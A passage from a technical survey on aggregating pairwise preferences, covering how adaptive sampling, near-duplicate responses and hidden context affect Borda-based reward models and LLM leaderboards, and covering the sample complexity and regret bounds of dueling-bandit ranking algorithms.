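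This matters for adaptive algorithms because many of them stop comparing an item once it has lost too often. Suppose an algorithm compares each pair 100 times, then drops C and keeps comparing A with B. After the first 300 comparisons, B has the highest fitted utility, but A overtakes it after more than 100 further comparisons between the two. They are tied at 200 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair, the same proportions as independent draws in which C's share is one fifth. An adaptive algorithm can therefore change the aggregate ranking as well as how quickly it is learned, and in this example the winner depends on when the algorithm stops.

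The problem arises in public rankings of language models. Users of Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. The site then ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the site showed new and highly ranked models more often than others. They argue that this could affect the ranking but did not test whether it did.

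Gölz and colleagues also calculated how much the sampling can matter in the worst case. They measured the loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model in which a factor β multiplies the differences in utility. When β is 10 and training can move the language model all the way to the Borda winner, the ratio is at most about 25 for every q.

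It can be much higher when training must keep the language model close to its starting point. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all the responses drawn for comparison are c, but the starting model almost never produces c, so training can choose only between a and b. For most people, the utility is 1 for c, 1/β for a and 0 for b, while a tiny minority likes only b. When β is 10, one such person in 5,000 is enough to make b slightly more likely than a to beat c. The reward model then ranks b above a, although a's average utility is about 500 times as high.

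These numbers require c to make up more than 99.99% of the draws, so they show what is possible, not what is typical. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the compared responses come from the starting model itself. They also prove that, for the same β, training towards a maximal lottery would keep the ratio at about 5 or less however the collector samples pairs, as long as each pair gets enough comparisons.

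### Near-copies

Sampling can also become uneven by accident, because drawing uniformly from a pool gives more weight to items that appear in it more than once. If the five judges' pool includes three extra copies of A, C makes up one sixth of the items and A comes first. Three extra copies of B instead would also reduce C's share to one sixth, so B would still lose.

Language models often produce many versions of one answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding a near-copy of a response can substantially change the scores of a standard reward model, however similar the copy is. Their remedy gives more weight to unusual responses. They represent each response as a point in space and define its weight as the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. For example, points at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25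 and 0.375. If a point is added very near the last corner, the original and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly. Fitting the reward model multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, so the learned ranking follows a Borda score in which opponents are drawn in proportion to these weights.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A standard reward model scored answers about romance highest on the original data, but answers about art highest when the team added near-copies. The weighted version gave each topic about the same score with and without the near-copies. The team designed the data to show the problem, and they note that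 the experiment does not show how common near-copies are in practice.

The weights also depend on how responses are represented as numbers, how the distance between them is measured, and which responses are considered possible. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together even though people judge them very differently. The guarantee doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that nearby responses have similar utilities for every annotator.

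### What comparisons leave out

Even with uniform sampling, the Borda order may not be what a developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else. The reward model learns to score the information low, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the grant.

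The fitted model cannot account for this harm because a comparison does not show how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score is its average percentile, which is the share of responses that a person likes less, counting ties as half, averaged over people. A response that changes someone's life therefore counts the same as one that is barely better than the alternatives, if both come top of that person's list.

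The effect does not require a selfish majority. In another of their examples, response a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a utility of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who gets 10 from a, and 1 for the rest. Response c has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. But the Borda scores are 0.60 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.25 for c, so the reward model ranks b first.

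No other way of fitting the comparisons can solve the problem in general. Suppose one response has a utility of 0 for everyone, and another has a utility of 3 for half of people and −1 for the other half. Each response wins half the time. The same would happen if the second response's utilities were 1 and −3, but its average utility would then be −1 instead of 1. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities under mild conditions if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response independently.

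### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution. The predicted probability that i beats j is then

Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(s(i)² + s(j)²))

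where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The other version learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities. A wide distribution is meant to indicate disagreement among the judgements rather than a shortage of data, so it should not narrow to a point as the data grow.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic collected. Annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds of label does not receive the criterion as an input, but the prompt often indicates which one applies. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into answering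 harmfully. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' helpfulness judgments on harmless prompts.

| Labels | Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | mean and deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
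| Both | mean and deviation, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | ten utilities, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | ten utilities, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse versions rank each response by the utility it has only a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful but helpful answer has a wide distribution of utilities, so its low end is poor even if its mean is high. Ranking this way reduced the number of harmful answers that came out ahead from 47 with the standard reward model to 25 with the ten-utility version. Learning a distribution without risk aversion made the results slightly worse.

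The method also detected the mixture of criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in utility that the responses explain. In the version with a mean and deviation, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. However, the relabelling made the hidden context stronger than in the original data, and the researchers tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Risk aversion could also make the Pell Grant case worse, because the response worth keeping in that case is the one that divides users.

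### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to stop an algorithm from changing the aggregate is to fix the opponent distribution, q, in advance. The algorithm can still choose which item to score next, but the opponent must be drawn from q, and an item's score should use only the comparisons in which the algorithm chose that item. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results would bring the problem back, because an item's score would then also depend on comparisons in which it was the opponent of an item the algorithm chose.

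This uses up comparisons on poor rivals. With three items and uniform draws, two thirds of the comparisons involve C, which none of the five judges ranks first. Someone also has to choose q. Nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt or draw from them uniformly, so the rivals for a language model's response usually come from a language model, and the scores depend on which one.

Someone who has already collected uneven data can reweight it. In the example with only 10 comparisons of A and C, each would have to count ten times to balance the 100 comparisons of each other pair. The estimate of p(A,C) would still have a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for 100 comparisons. Reweighting cannot help with a pair that nobody has compared, which is a serious limit for language models because each response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping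 similar responses, which gives more data per group but requires deciding which responses count as similar.

Another possibility, raised by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to train a model to predict the preference probability for each pair and choose the aggregation rule afterwards. The developer could then use the same predictions to compute Borda scores with any opponent distribution, or Copeland scores. This separates the choice of pairs from the choice of rule, but only if the predictions are accurate for pairs that the algorithm rarely chose.

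None of these methods recovers the interests of a minority that the Borda score underweights. To account for those interests, developers can sort annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices and train a separate reward model for each group, as Halpern and colleagues describe. The chatbot in the Pell Grant example could then give different answers to high-income and low-income students, if it could tell them apart.

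Such models need more information about each annotator. If everyone provides one comparison and the results split evenly, nobody can tell whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of annotator under certain assumptions about their utilities. Each group's reward model is also trained on less data than a single shared model would be. And if the language model must give everyone the same answer, the developer still needs a rule for combining the groups.

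## Finding the Borda winner or ranking with few comparisons

A collector who fixes the opponent distribution in advance can still choose how many comparisons each item gets. If opponents are drawn uniformly at random, finding the Borda winner becomes an ordinary bandit problem, which researchers already knew how to solve.

### The Borda reduction

Take an item i, draw one of the other K − 1 items uniformly at random, and ask someone to compare the two. Item i wins with probability

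Σ p(i,j) / (K − 1) = s(i)

with the sum running over its rivals j. The result is therefore a coin toss whose chance of heads is i's Borda score. The random draw also gives every item almost the same mix of rivals, so their shares of wins are comparable. A learner can now treat item i as an arm that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and any algorithm that finds the best arm will find the Borda winner. Jamieson and colleagues call this the Borda reduction. It works for every preference matrix, with or without cycles.

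The learner can estimate Borda scores without estimating the full matrix of win probabilities, which saves many comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 740 comparisons are enough to estimate an item's Borda score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of items. For 100 items, that is 74,000 comparisons, while estimating all 4,950 win probabilities to the same accuracy would take about 3.7 million.

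The reduction also wastes some information, though the loss turns out to be small. The learner uses a comparison of i with a random rival j to score i but not j, although the result is also evidence about j. It also ignores the links between scores. For example, the scores must average one half, and two items cannot both have a score of 1, because one of them must lose when they are compared.

### Active Ranking, step by step

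Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, built an algorithm on this reduction that can find the best item, the top k or a full ranking. For the top k, it works like this:

1. Compare each unsettled item once with a rival drawn at random from all the other items.
2. Update the item's estimated score, which is its share of wins in the comparisons made to score it.
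3. Sort the unsettled items by estimated score and mark the cutoff between those that would make the top k and those that would not.
4. Put an item in the top group if its estimate is more than 4α above the first estimate below the cutoff. Put it in the bottom group if its estimate is more than 4α below the last estimate above the cutoff.
5. Stop when every item is in a group. Otherwise start another round.

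When the algorithm places an item in the top group, it has one fewer place to fill. For example, if it is finding the top three of ten items and has settled one of the three, it then looks for the top two of the remaining nine. It still uses settled items as opponents, because removing them would change the opponent distribution and therefore the Borda score it estimates.

The margin α shrinks as the number of rounds t grows:

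α = √(ln(125 × K × ln(1.12t) / δ) / t)

Here δ is the chance of error that the collector will tolerate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate stays within α of the true score in every round. This guarantee is stronger than that of an ordinary confidence interval, which holds only at one chosen moment. The algorithm needs the stronger guarantee because it checks the results after each round, so a lucky streak in any round could mislead it.

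The factor of 4 allows for several errors at once. The item's estimate and the estimate at the cutoff may each be off by α. The estimate at the cutoff may also belong to the wrong item, whose true score can differ by up to 2α from the true score at the cutoff.

Suppose five items have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the collector wants the top two with a 10% tolerance. If the estimates equalled the true scores, the item at 0.1 would settle after about 470 rounds. The items at 0.9 and 0.3 would take about 1,070 rounds each, and those at 0.7 and 0.5, on either side of the cutoff, about 4,350 each. The total is roughly 11,300 comparisons, a lot for five items with widely spaced scores.

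Most of that number comes from conservative constants. Heckel and colleagues ran the algorithm on these same five scores with a much smaller α, and its error rate stayed within the tolerance. With that α, the same arithmetic gives about 300 comparisons. The proof does not cover the smaller α, so a collector who uses that value loses the formal guarantee.

### Why the cost depends on squared gaps

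For an item in the true top k, define its gap as the difference between its score and that of item k + 1. For any other item, the gap is the difference from item k. Heckel and colleagues proved that Active Ranking needs at most on the order of

ln(K/δ) × Σ 1 / gap(i)²

comparisons, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of a logarithm. The sum runs over all items, so each one adds a cost that depends on how close it is to the cutoff.

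The gap is squared because the average of t coin tosses typically misses the true value by about 0.5/√t, so t has to grow in proportion to 1/gap² to keep the error below the gap. For the same reason, halving a pair's margin quadruples the comparisons it needs.

Choosing rivals more cleverly cannot avoid this in general. Suppose item b trails the best item by a gap g, and consider a second matrix in which b's chance against every rival is higher by slightly more than g, so that b comes first. A reliable algorithm must give different answers for the two matrices, but only comparisons that involve b can distinguish them. Because b's chance of winning each of these comparisons differs by only about g, each one supplies at most about 16g² units of evidence, in the measure that the proof uses. The algorithm needs ln(1/(2δ)) units in total, so b must take part in at least ln(1/(2δ)) / (16g²) comparisons,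 whichever rivals it faces.

Applying the argument to every item gives a lower bound with the same sum of 1/gap². The bound holds for matrices whose entries lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and for algorithms that are reliable over a wider range of matrices. Active Ranking is therefore close to optimal on each matrix with entries between 3/8 and 5/8, not only in the worst case. Jamieson and colleagues had already proved such a bound for finding the single best item.

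The bounds are much better at describing how the number of comparisons grows than at predicting the number itself. For one of 100 items with a gap of 0.05 and a 5% tolerance, the lower bound is 58 comparisons, while the proof of the upper bound gives about 2.3 million.

### Counting wins on random pairs

A simpler method is to choose pairs at random before seeing any results, then rank the items by the number of comparisons they win. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed this passive method. They call it Copeland counting, but it counts individual comparisons won, not rivals beaten, so it estimates the Borda order. It finds the top k with high probability after on the order of

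K × ln K / gap²

comparisons, where the gap is now the one between items k and k + 1. They proved that no other way of analysing such data can do better by more than a constant factor, even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. The constant is large, since the number of comparisons that guarantees success is about 3,000 times the number below which failure is likely on some matrices. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) narrows this range.

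The passive method spends as much on every item as on the hardest one, while Active Ranking stops scoring an item once its place is clear. Take 100 items whose Borda scores are 0.005 apart. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Goal | Active Ranking | Passive counting |
|---|---|---|
| Best item | 105,000 | 4 million |
| Top ten | 127,000 | 4 million |
| Full ranking | 4 million | 4 million |

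Including the factor ln K would raise the passive figure to 18 million, but the adaptive figures would also rise by their own logarithmic factors. It is therefore fairer to leave the logarithms out of both, in which case the adaptive method finds the best item with about 1/38 as many comparisons. Of its 105,000 comparisons, 80,000 are used to score the top two items, while the bottom fifty need only about 400 in total.

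Adaptive sampling stops helping in the last row, a full ranking of evenly spaced items, because every item has a neighbour 0.005 away and none is easy to drop early. It also helps little if all the top k items have one score and all the rest have another. If the scores spread evenly over a fixed range, the number of comparisons needed to find the best item grows as K² with Active Ranking and K³ with passive counting, so the reduction in comparisons is greater for longer lists.

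Active ranking was hardly more accurate than plain counting in a test with few items. In *Interestingness First Classifiers*, Sato (2025) had a language model judge which of two measurements would make a more interesting predictor, such as humidity or carbon dioxide for predicting whether a room is occupied. The two datasets had five and seven measurements. Sato treated the scores from 4,096 comparisons as the truth and measured how close each method came to them with 8 to 256 comparisons. Active ranking was also harder to run in parallel, because each choice of pair depends on earlier results.

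The published formula for α explains why the two methods would perform alike at this scale. With five items and a 10% tolerance, 4α stays above 1 until each item has had about 165 comparisons. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so until then the algorithm cannot settle any item and keeps comparing all of them equally often. It would need over 800 comparisons in total before it could drop its first item, and Sato stopped at 256. Sato also measured the average error over all the scores, which the algorithm is not designed to reduce when it looks for the best item.

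The result is still useful to anyone with a short list and a small budget, who can simply count wins. The difficulty with parallel work matters less for long lists, because all the comparisons in one round can run at the same time. A collector can also run 50 rounds between checks and make at most 49 unnecessary comparisons per item. But if a language model supplies cheap judgements within seconds, saving time may matter more than saving comparisons.

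### What the Bradley–Terry model saves

Someone who believes the Bradley–Terry model might expect to need far fewer comparisons, since 100 utilities replace 4,950 probabilities. Heckel and colleagues proved that the model saves at most a logarithmic factor when outcomes are noisy. Even an algorithm that knows the link function needs at least

c × ln(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1 / gap(i)²

comparisons on average. The constant c is 0.164 if all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4. Nor are Bradley–Terry matrices easier as a group. For any Borda scores that a noisy matrix can have, some Bradley–Terry matrix has the same scores.

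The hard part is separating items that are nearly equal, and the model doesn't make that easier. Suppose two items differ in utility by a small amount d. In a direct comparison, the better one wins with probability of about 0.5 + 0.25d. Against a rival that both beat three times in four, their chances of winning differ by about 0.19d. If all win probabilities lie between 1/4 and 3/4, the gap in Borda scores is therefore between about 0.19d and 0.25d. A direct comparison shows the difference only slightly more clearly than comparisons with random rivals do.

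Active Ranking can be inefficient when outcomes are nearly certain. Suppose there are 100 items and the better one always wins, which is the limit of a Bradley–Terry model as the utilities move further apart. The top two items both beat the other 98, so their results differ only when they meet. Each meets the other in only 1 of 99 random pairings on average, so their Borda scores are only 1/99 apart. Active Ranking then needs about 26,000 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a knockout tournament finds the best item in 99.

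Human judgements are often noisy enough for the theorem to apply. In the Mechanical Turk tasks with correct answers, people comparing items were wrong between 6% and 40% of the time. But methods based on sorting have an advantage when a list contains some very unequal pairs.

Heckel and colleagues tested both cases in simulations with ten items. They compared Active Ranking, using a smaller α than the proof requires, with PLPAC and Beat the Mean, two algorithms for finding the best item. PLPAC relies on sorting and assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Beat the Mean assumes a form of strong stochastic transitivity and a limit on how fast margins add up. They varied the largest win probability in the matrix from 0.65 to 0.99. Active Ranking needed the fewest comparisons over most of this range, but the other two needed fewer when this probability was very close to 1.

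The team then replaced a growing share of the entries in a Bradley–Terry matrix with random numbers between 0 and 1. Active Ranking still found the Borda winner within its error tolerance, and the number of comparisons it needed stayed proportional to the sum of 1/gap². The other two algorithms needed many more comparisons and often returned the wrong item, even when only a small share of the entries had changed.

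This is a hard test for these algorithms because a random entry can turn a narrow win into a near-certain loss, and the item they look for may no longer be the Borda winner. Heckel and colleagues acknowledge that neither algorithm was designed for such data. Still, a collector rarely knows how well the Bradley–Terry model fits before collecting the data, and there is little to gain from relying on it when judgements are noisy.

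### When a few rivals make the difference

Some matrices have a structure that makes the Borda winner easier to find. Jamieson and colleagues describe two matrices with almost the same Borda gaps but different difficulty. With 100 items, the top two could have Borda scores about 0.002 apart in both matrices and lead all the others by about 0.25. In the first matrix, the 0.002 gap comes entirely from a single rival, against which the top two's chances of winning differ by 0.2. In the second, their chances differ by 0.002 against every rival.

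A learner that knows it faces the first matrix, but not which item is which, can find the Borda winner in about 27,000 comparisons. It first compares each item with about 220 randomly chosen others, which is enough to discard the bottom 98. It then compares each of the remaining two with every other item about 25 times and looks for the one item whose results distinguish them. The second matrix has no such item, and separating the top two takes on the order of 250,000 comparisons.

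This shortcut is unsafe unless the kind of matrix is known in advance, because tiny differences against the other 97 rivals could add up to more than the one large difference and reverse the order. The lower bound therefore applies to the first matrix too if the algorithm must be reliable on every matrix.

Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS) gives up that requirement. In each round it draws one item at random and compares all the remaining candidates with it. It drops a candidate for either of two reasons:

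- Its estimated Borda score is clearly below another candidate's, as in the ordinary reduction.
- It clearly loses to another candidate on a partial score. To compute this, the algorithm finds the k rivals against which the two candidates' results differ most, adds up those differences and includes the result of comparing the candidates directly.

The partial score is less noisy because it leaves out the rivals against which the two candidates do about equally well. It gives the right answer if the candidates' differences against rivals outside the chosen k are small compared with the partial gap. Under that assumption, the number of comparisons needed to eliminate a close competitor can fall by a factor of about K/(k + 1)². With 100 items, this factor is 25 for k = 1 but less than 3 for k = 5, the value Jamieson and colleagues recommend for typical problems.

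"Sparse Dueling Bandits" tested SECS on two Microsoft web-search datasets. Each item was a ranking method that sorted documents by one feature, with 136 features in one dataset and 46 in the other. Two methods were compared by drawing a pair of documents and checking which method's order agreed with human relevance labels. If the methods agreed with each other, a coin toss decided the winner. The experiments used the resulting win probabilities to simulate comparisons. For small values of k, SECS needed as few as half the comparisons of the ordinary reduction, but this advantage disappeared as k grew. SECS returned the Borda winner in all 75 runs at each setting.

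The experiment favoured SECS in some ways. Jamieson and colleagues removed one ranking method from the larger dataset because its score was very close to the best and its results did not fit the sparse pattern. They also replaced a constant of 6 in the second elimination rule with 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds. The datasets support using Borda as the target, because one had no Condorcet winner and the Condorcet winner in the other came second by Borda score.

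### Accepting a few mistakes

Many of the comparisons needed to find the top k items go to items near the cutoff, where mistakes matter least. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) therefore allows up to h wrong items in the top group. Its algorithm, Hamming-LUCB, only has to separate the best k − h of the K items from the worst K − k − h. The 2h items in the middle can go on either side.

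The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each item's score. In each round it finds the item in the presumed top group with the lowest lower bound and the item in the presumed bottom group with the highest upper bound. It scores each again, unless an item in the adjacent part of the middle group has a wider interval, in which case it scores that item instead. It stops when the lowest lower bound in the top group is at least the highest upper bound in the bottom group.

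For the 100 items spaced 0.005 apart, finding the exact top ten takes about 127,000 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Allowing two wrong items reduces this to about 20,000, because the algorithm only has to separate the eighth item from the thirteenth instead of the tenth from the eleventh. When scores are spread fairly evenly, the number of comparisons falls roughly in proportion to h.

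The researchers confirmed this in a simulation based on an opinion survey, with the top 35 of 263 proposals as the target. Hamming-LUCB also needed far fewer comparisons than a version of Active Ranking that stopped early. Hamming-LUCB can still waste comparisons if a large group of items near the cutoff is almost tied, because it uses comparisons to separate some of them precisely when assigning the whole group at random would be accurate enough.

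### How opinion surveys use pairs

The 263 proposals came from a survey on All Our Ideas, a free website where anyone can set up a survey made of pairwise choices. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes the site, whose users had by then created about 5,000 surveys and collected 5 million responses. The New York City Mayor's Office used it to ask residents which of two ideas would do more for "a greener, greater New York City". The survey began with 25 ideas, and over about four months 1,436 people made 31,893 choices and added 464 ideas of their own.

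Even if all these choices had been among the 263 proposals, each proposal would have appeared about 240 times on average. That would give its score a standard error of about 0.03, enough to separate popular proposals from unpopular ones but not to rank proposals with similar scores. Heckel and colleagues argue, based on the spread of the estimated scores, that an adaptive method would have found the top proposals with many fewer choices.

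Active Ranking did not test its algorithm on live respondents, and the algorithm assumes a fixed list of items. When respondents can add ideas to a survey, each new idea needs many comparisons to catch up with the others. It also changes every other idea's Borda score, because each score depends on the full pool of rivals.

### How AI leaderboards choose pairs

Public leaderboards for language models face the same problem on a larger scale. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so that is about 200 votes per pair. The site first concentrated votes on models of similar strength, because their order was the most uncertain. Its developers then designed a rule that chooses each pair with probability proportional to

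√(v/N) − √(v/(N + 1))

where N is the number of votes on that pair so far and v is an estimate of the variance. This is how much one more vote should narrow the pair's confidence interval. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the first is about eight times as likely to come next.

The rule is designed to reduce uncertainty about every pair. Unlike Active Ranking, it does not focus on the top of the list or stop scoring a model whose place is clear. Someone who cares about a single model can restrict the rule to pairs that include that model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) uses this version as a baseline for a method that chooses comparisons by their predicted effect on the uncertainty in the model's score.

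Chiang and colleagues also correct for the uneven sampling when they fit the Bradley–Terry model. They divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site chose its pair. Votes on rarely shown pairs therefore count more, and with enough votes the fitted order is the Borda order.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons for platforms to sample unevenly. Comparing close competitors resolves their order, showing new models often gives them a score quickly, and showing highly ranked models keeps users satisfied. The rankings can still be very uncertain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the data were consistent with the first-place model having any rank from 1 to 29.

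Sargent and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by using a language model as a judge to predict which response people would prefer, for every pair of models, on a large set of prompts that have no human votes. They then use the human votes to correct the judge's errors, again giving more weight to rarely shown pairs. The method learns how much weight to give the judge's predictions on each pair, and uses only the human votes where those predictions are uninformative.

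In experiments built from real prompts, responses and judge scores, the combined data established the order of two models, or a model's place in the top few, more often than human votes alone. The improvement held under several adaptive sampling rules.

Sargent and colleagues proved that if the chance of showing a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win probability can improve at the usual rate, unless the judge predicts every individual vote perfectly. So even with a very good judge, a platform must keep showing any pair whose win probability it is estimating. Active Ranking avoids this requirement because it only has to determine on which side of a cutoff each item belongs.

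A leaderboard can meet the requirement by giving every pair a small minimum chance of being chosen and allocating the remaining votes freely. With 1,225 pairs, a minimum chance of 1 in 5,000 per pair uses about a quarter of the votes. A better judge allows a lower minimum, which leaves more votes for comparisons that are cheap to run or that users enjoy. In simulations, this reduced the cost of evaluation by up to 53% with no loss of precision.

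## Borda regret: the cost of comparing poor items

Active Ranking uses poor items as rivals as freely as good ones, which a company that learns from live customers would rather avoid. Borda regret measures what this costs. For a round that compares items i and j, it is

s* − ½ × (s(i) + s(j))

where s(i) is the Borda score of i and s* is the highest score of any item. The learner's total regret is the sum over all rounds. In the five-judge example, B has a score of 0.7, A has 0.6 and C has 0.2. Comparing A with B therefore costs 0.05, comparing B with C costs 0.25, and comparing A with C costs 0.3. Only a comparison of B with itself is free.

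In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) proved how low an algorithm can keep this regret in the worst case. This worst-case regret grows faster than in an ordinary bandit because a learner may have to show poor items to find out which good item is best.

### A random rival in every round

The Borda reduction, which scores an item by its results against random rivals, finds the Borda winner but doesn't keep Borda regret low. Suppose a learner already favours B and keeps comparing it with random rivals. The rival is A half the time and C half the time, so the average regret is 0.15 per round, or 150,000 over a million rounds. Because Borda scores average one half, comparing any item with a random rival adds average regret of at least half the winner's lead over one half. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however good the learner's estimates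 become.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, point out that this problem disappears if regret counts only the item that the learner chose to score. An ordinary bandit algorithm then achieves regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. But the customer sees both items, so it is more natural to charge for both. (Their own definition leaves out the factor of one half, which doubles every figure without changing how regret grows.)

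Drawing rivals only from the items that look good would reduce regret but change the opponent distribution and possibly the winner. Instead, the learner could explore with random rivals for a while and then compare the apparent winner with itself. This approach is close to the best possible if the learner explores for the right length of time.

### Good items that differ only against bad ones

The proof by Saha and colleagues uses a preference matrix in which half the items are good and half are bad. One good item has a higher chance of beating bad items than the other good items do, by a small amount ε.

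| | Against a good item | Against a bad item | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best item | 0.5 | 0.9 + ε | 0.7 + ε/2 |
| Other good items | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bad items | about 0.1 | 0.5 | about 0.3 |

The scores here count each item as having tied with itself, which keeps the numbers round and does not affect the order.

Comparing two good items adds at most ε/2 regret, but each wins with probability 1/2, so the result provides no information about which is best. Only comparing a good item with a bad one provides that information, and each such comparison adds about 0.2 regret. Identifying the bad items for the learner at the start does not help, because it must still show them repeatedly to find the best item, as the good items differ only in how often they beat bad ones.

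Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for each good item, so finding the best one adds regret on the order of K/ε². A learner that doesn't find it incurs regret of about ε in each of the T rounds. Ignoring constants, a learner's regret is at least the smaller of K/ε² and εT.

In an ordinary bandit, pulling an arm that falls short by ε adds only ε to the regret and also provides information about that arm. The same number of pulls, K/ε², therefore adds K/ε. A learner can also stop pulling the worst arms early, which lowers the regret from further exploration. Wu and colleagues observe that in the hard Borda case this regret never falls, however much the learner has already explored.

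### Where the two-thirds power comes from

Suppose the learner compares random pairs for N rounds, then picks the item with the highest estimated score and compares it with itself in the remaining rounds. Each exploration round has a cost of constant size, so exploring costs about N. Each item gets about N/K comparisons, which leaves an error of about √(K/N) in its estimated score. The learner may therefore pick an item that falls short by that much in each later round. Ignoring constants, the total is

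N + T × √(K/N)

The two terms are equal when N is K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and the total is then close to its minimum. With 10 items and a million rounds, N is about 21,500 and the total is about 43,000. Exploring for only 5,000 rounds would raise the total to about 50,000 because the error would be larger, and exploring for 100,000 rounds would raise it to 110,000.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. If ε is (K/T)^(1/3), both K/ε² and εT equal K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so a learner's regret on the hard matrix is of this order whether or not it finds the best item. The matrix is fixed, so the bound applies even when preferences are stable.

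For the same K and T, an ordinary bandit has a worst-case regret on the order of √(KT), or about 3,200, compared with 21,500 for Borda regret. Borda regret is larger by a factor of (T/K)^(1/6), which is 6.8 here and grows by about half each time the number of rounds increases tenfold.

### The size of the gap

The worst case occurs when Δ, the gap between the best item's Borda score and the others' scores, is intermediate in size. If Δ is large, the learner finds the best item quickly. If Δ is tiny, picking the wrong item adds little regret. The table shows this for 10 items and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

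| Gap Δ | Finding the best item, Borda regret (K/Δ²) | Finding the best item, ordinary bandit (K/Δ) | Settling for another item (ΔT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 25,000 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 0.003 | 1.1 million | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A learner does best to choose the option with less regret. That regret is highest at a gap of about 0.02 for Borda regret and about 0.003 for an ordinary bandit. Borda regret is therefore not always a serious problem. In the T-shirt example, the Borda winner leads the Condorcet winner by 0.43 and every other design by more, so K/Δ² is only about 50.

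Saha and colleagues proved that K/Δ² is the right rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Their result allows preferences to change, as long as at every round one item's average Borda score so far exceeds every other item's by at least Δ. Their algorithm achieves this rate by comparing random pairs until one item's lower confidence bound is above every other item's upper bound, then comparing that item with itself. It does not drop weak items along the way. Dropping them would reduce regret only slightly, because the random rival adds constant regret anyway.

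The exception is when K is 2, because the only informative comparison is between the two items themselves. Each such comparison adds only Δ/2 to the regret, so total regret is on the order of 1/Δ. With three items, it is again on the order of 1/Δ².

As with Active Ranking, the constants are large. With 10 items, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and a 5% tolerance for error, the algorithm would explore for about 317,000 rounds even if every estimate equalled the true score. The proven upper bound on regret is 1.27 million, which is uninformative because regret is at most 1 per round and so cannot exceed a million.

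### Grades do not remove the problem

*Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback* (Xu, Honda and Sugiyama, 2018) studies a setting in which the learner shows one item each round, without a rival, and receives a grade such as "irrelevant" or "relevant". Regret counts only that item's shortfall in Borda score. One item beats another if it would get a higher grade, with ties split evenly, so the learner can estimate every win probability from the grades without comparisons. Its regret still depends on 1/Δ² in the worst case.

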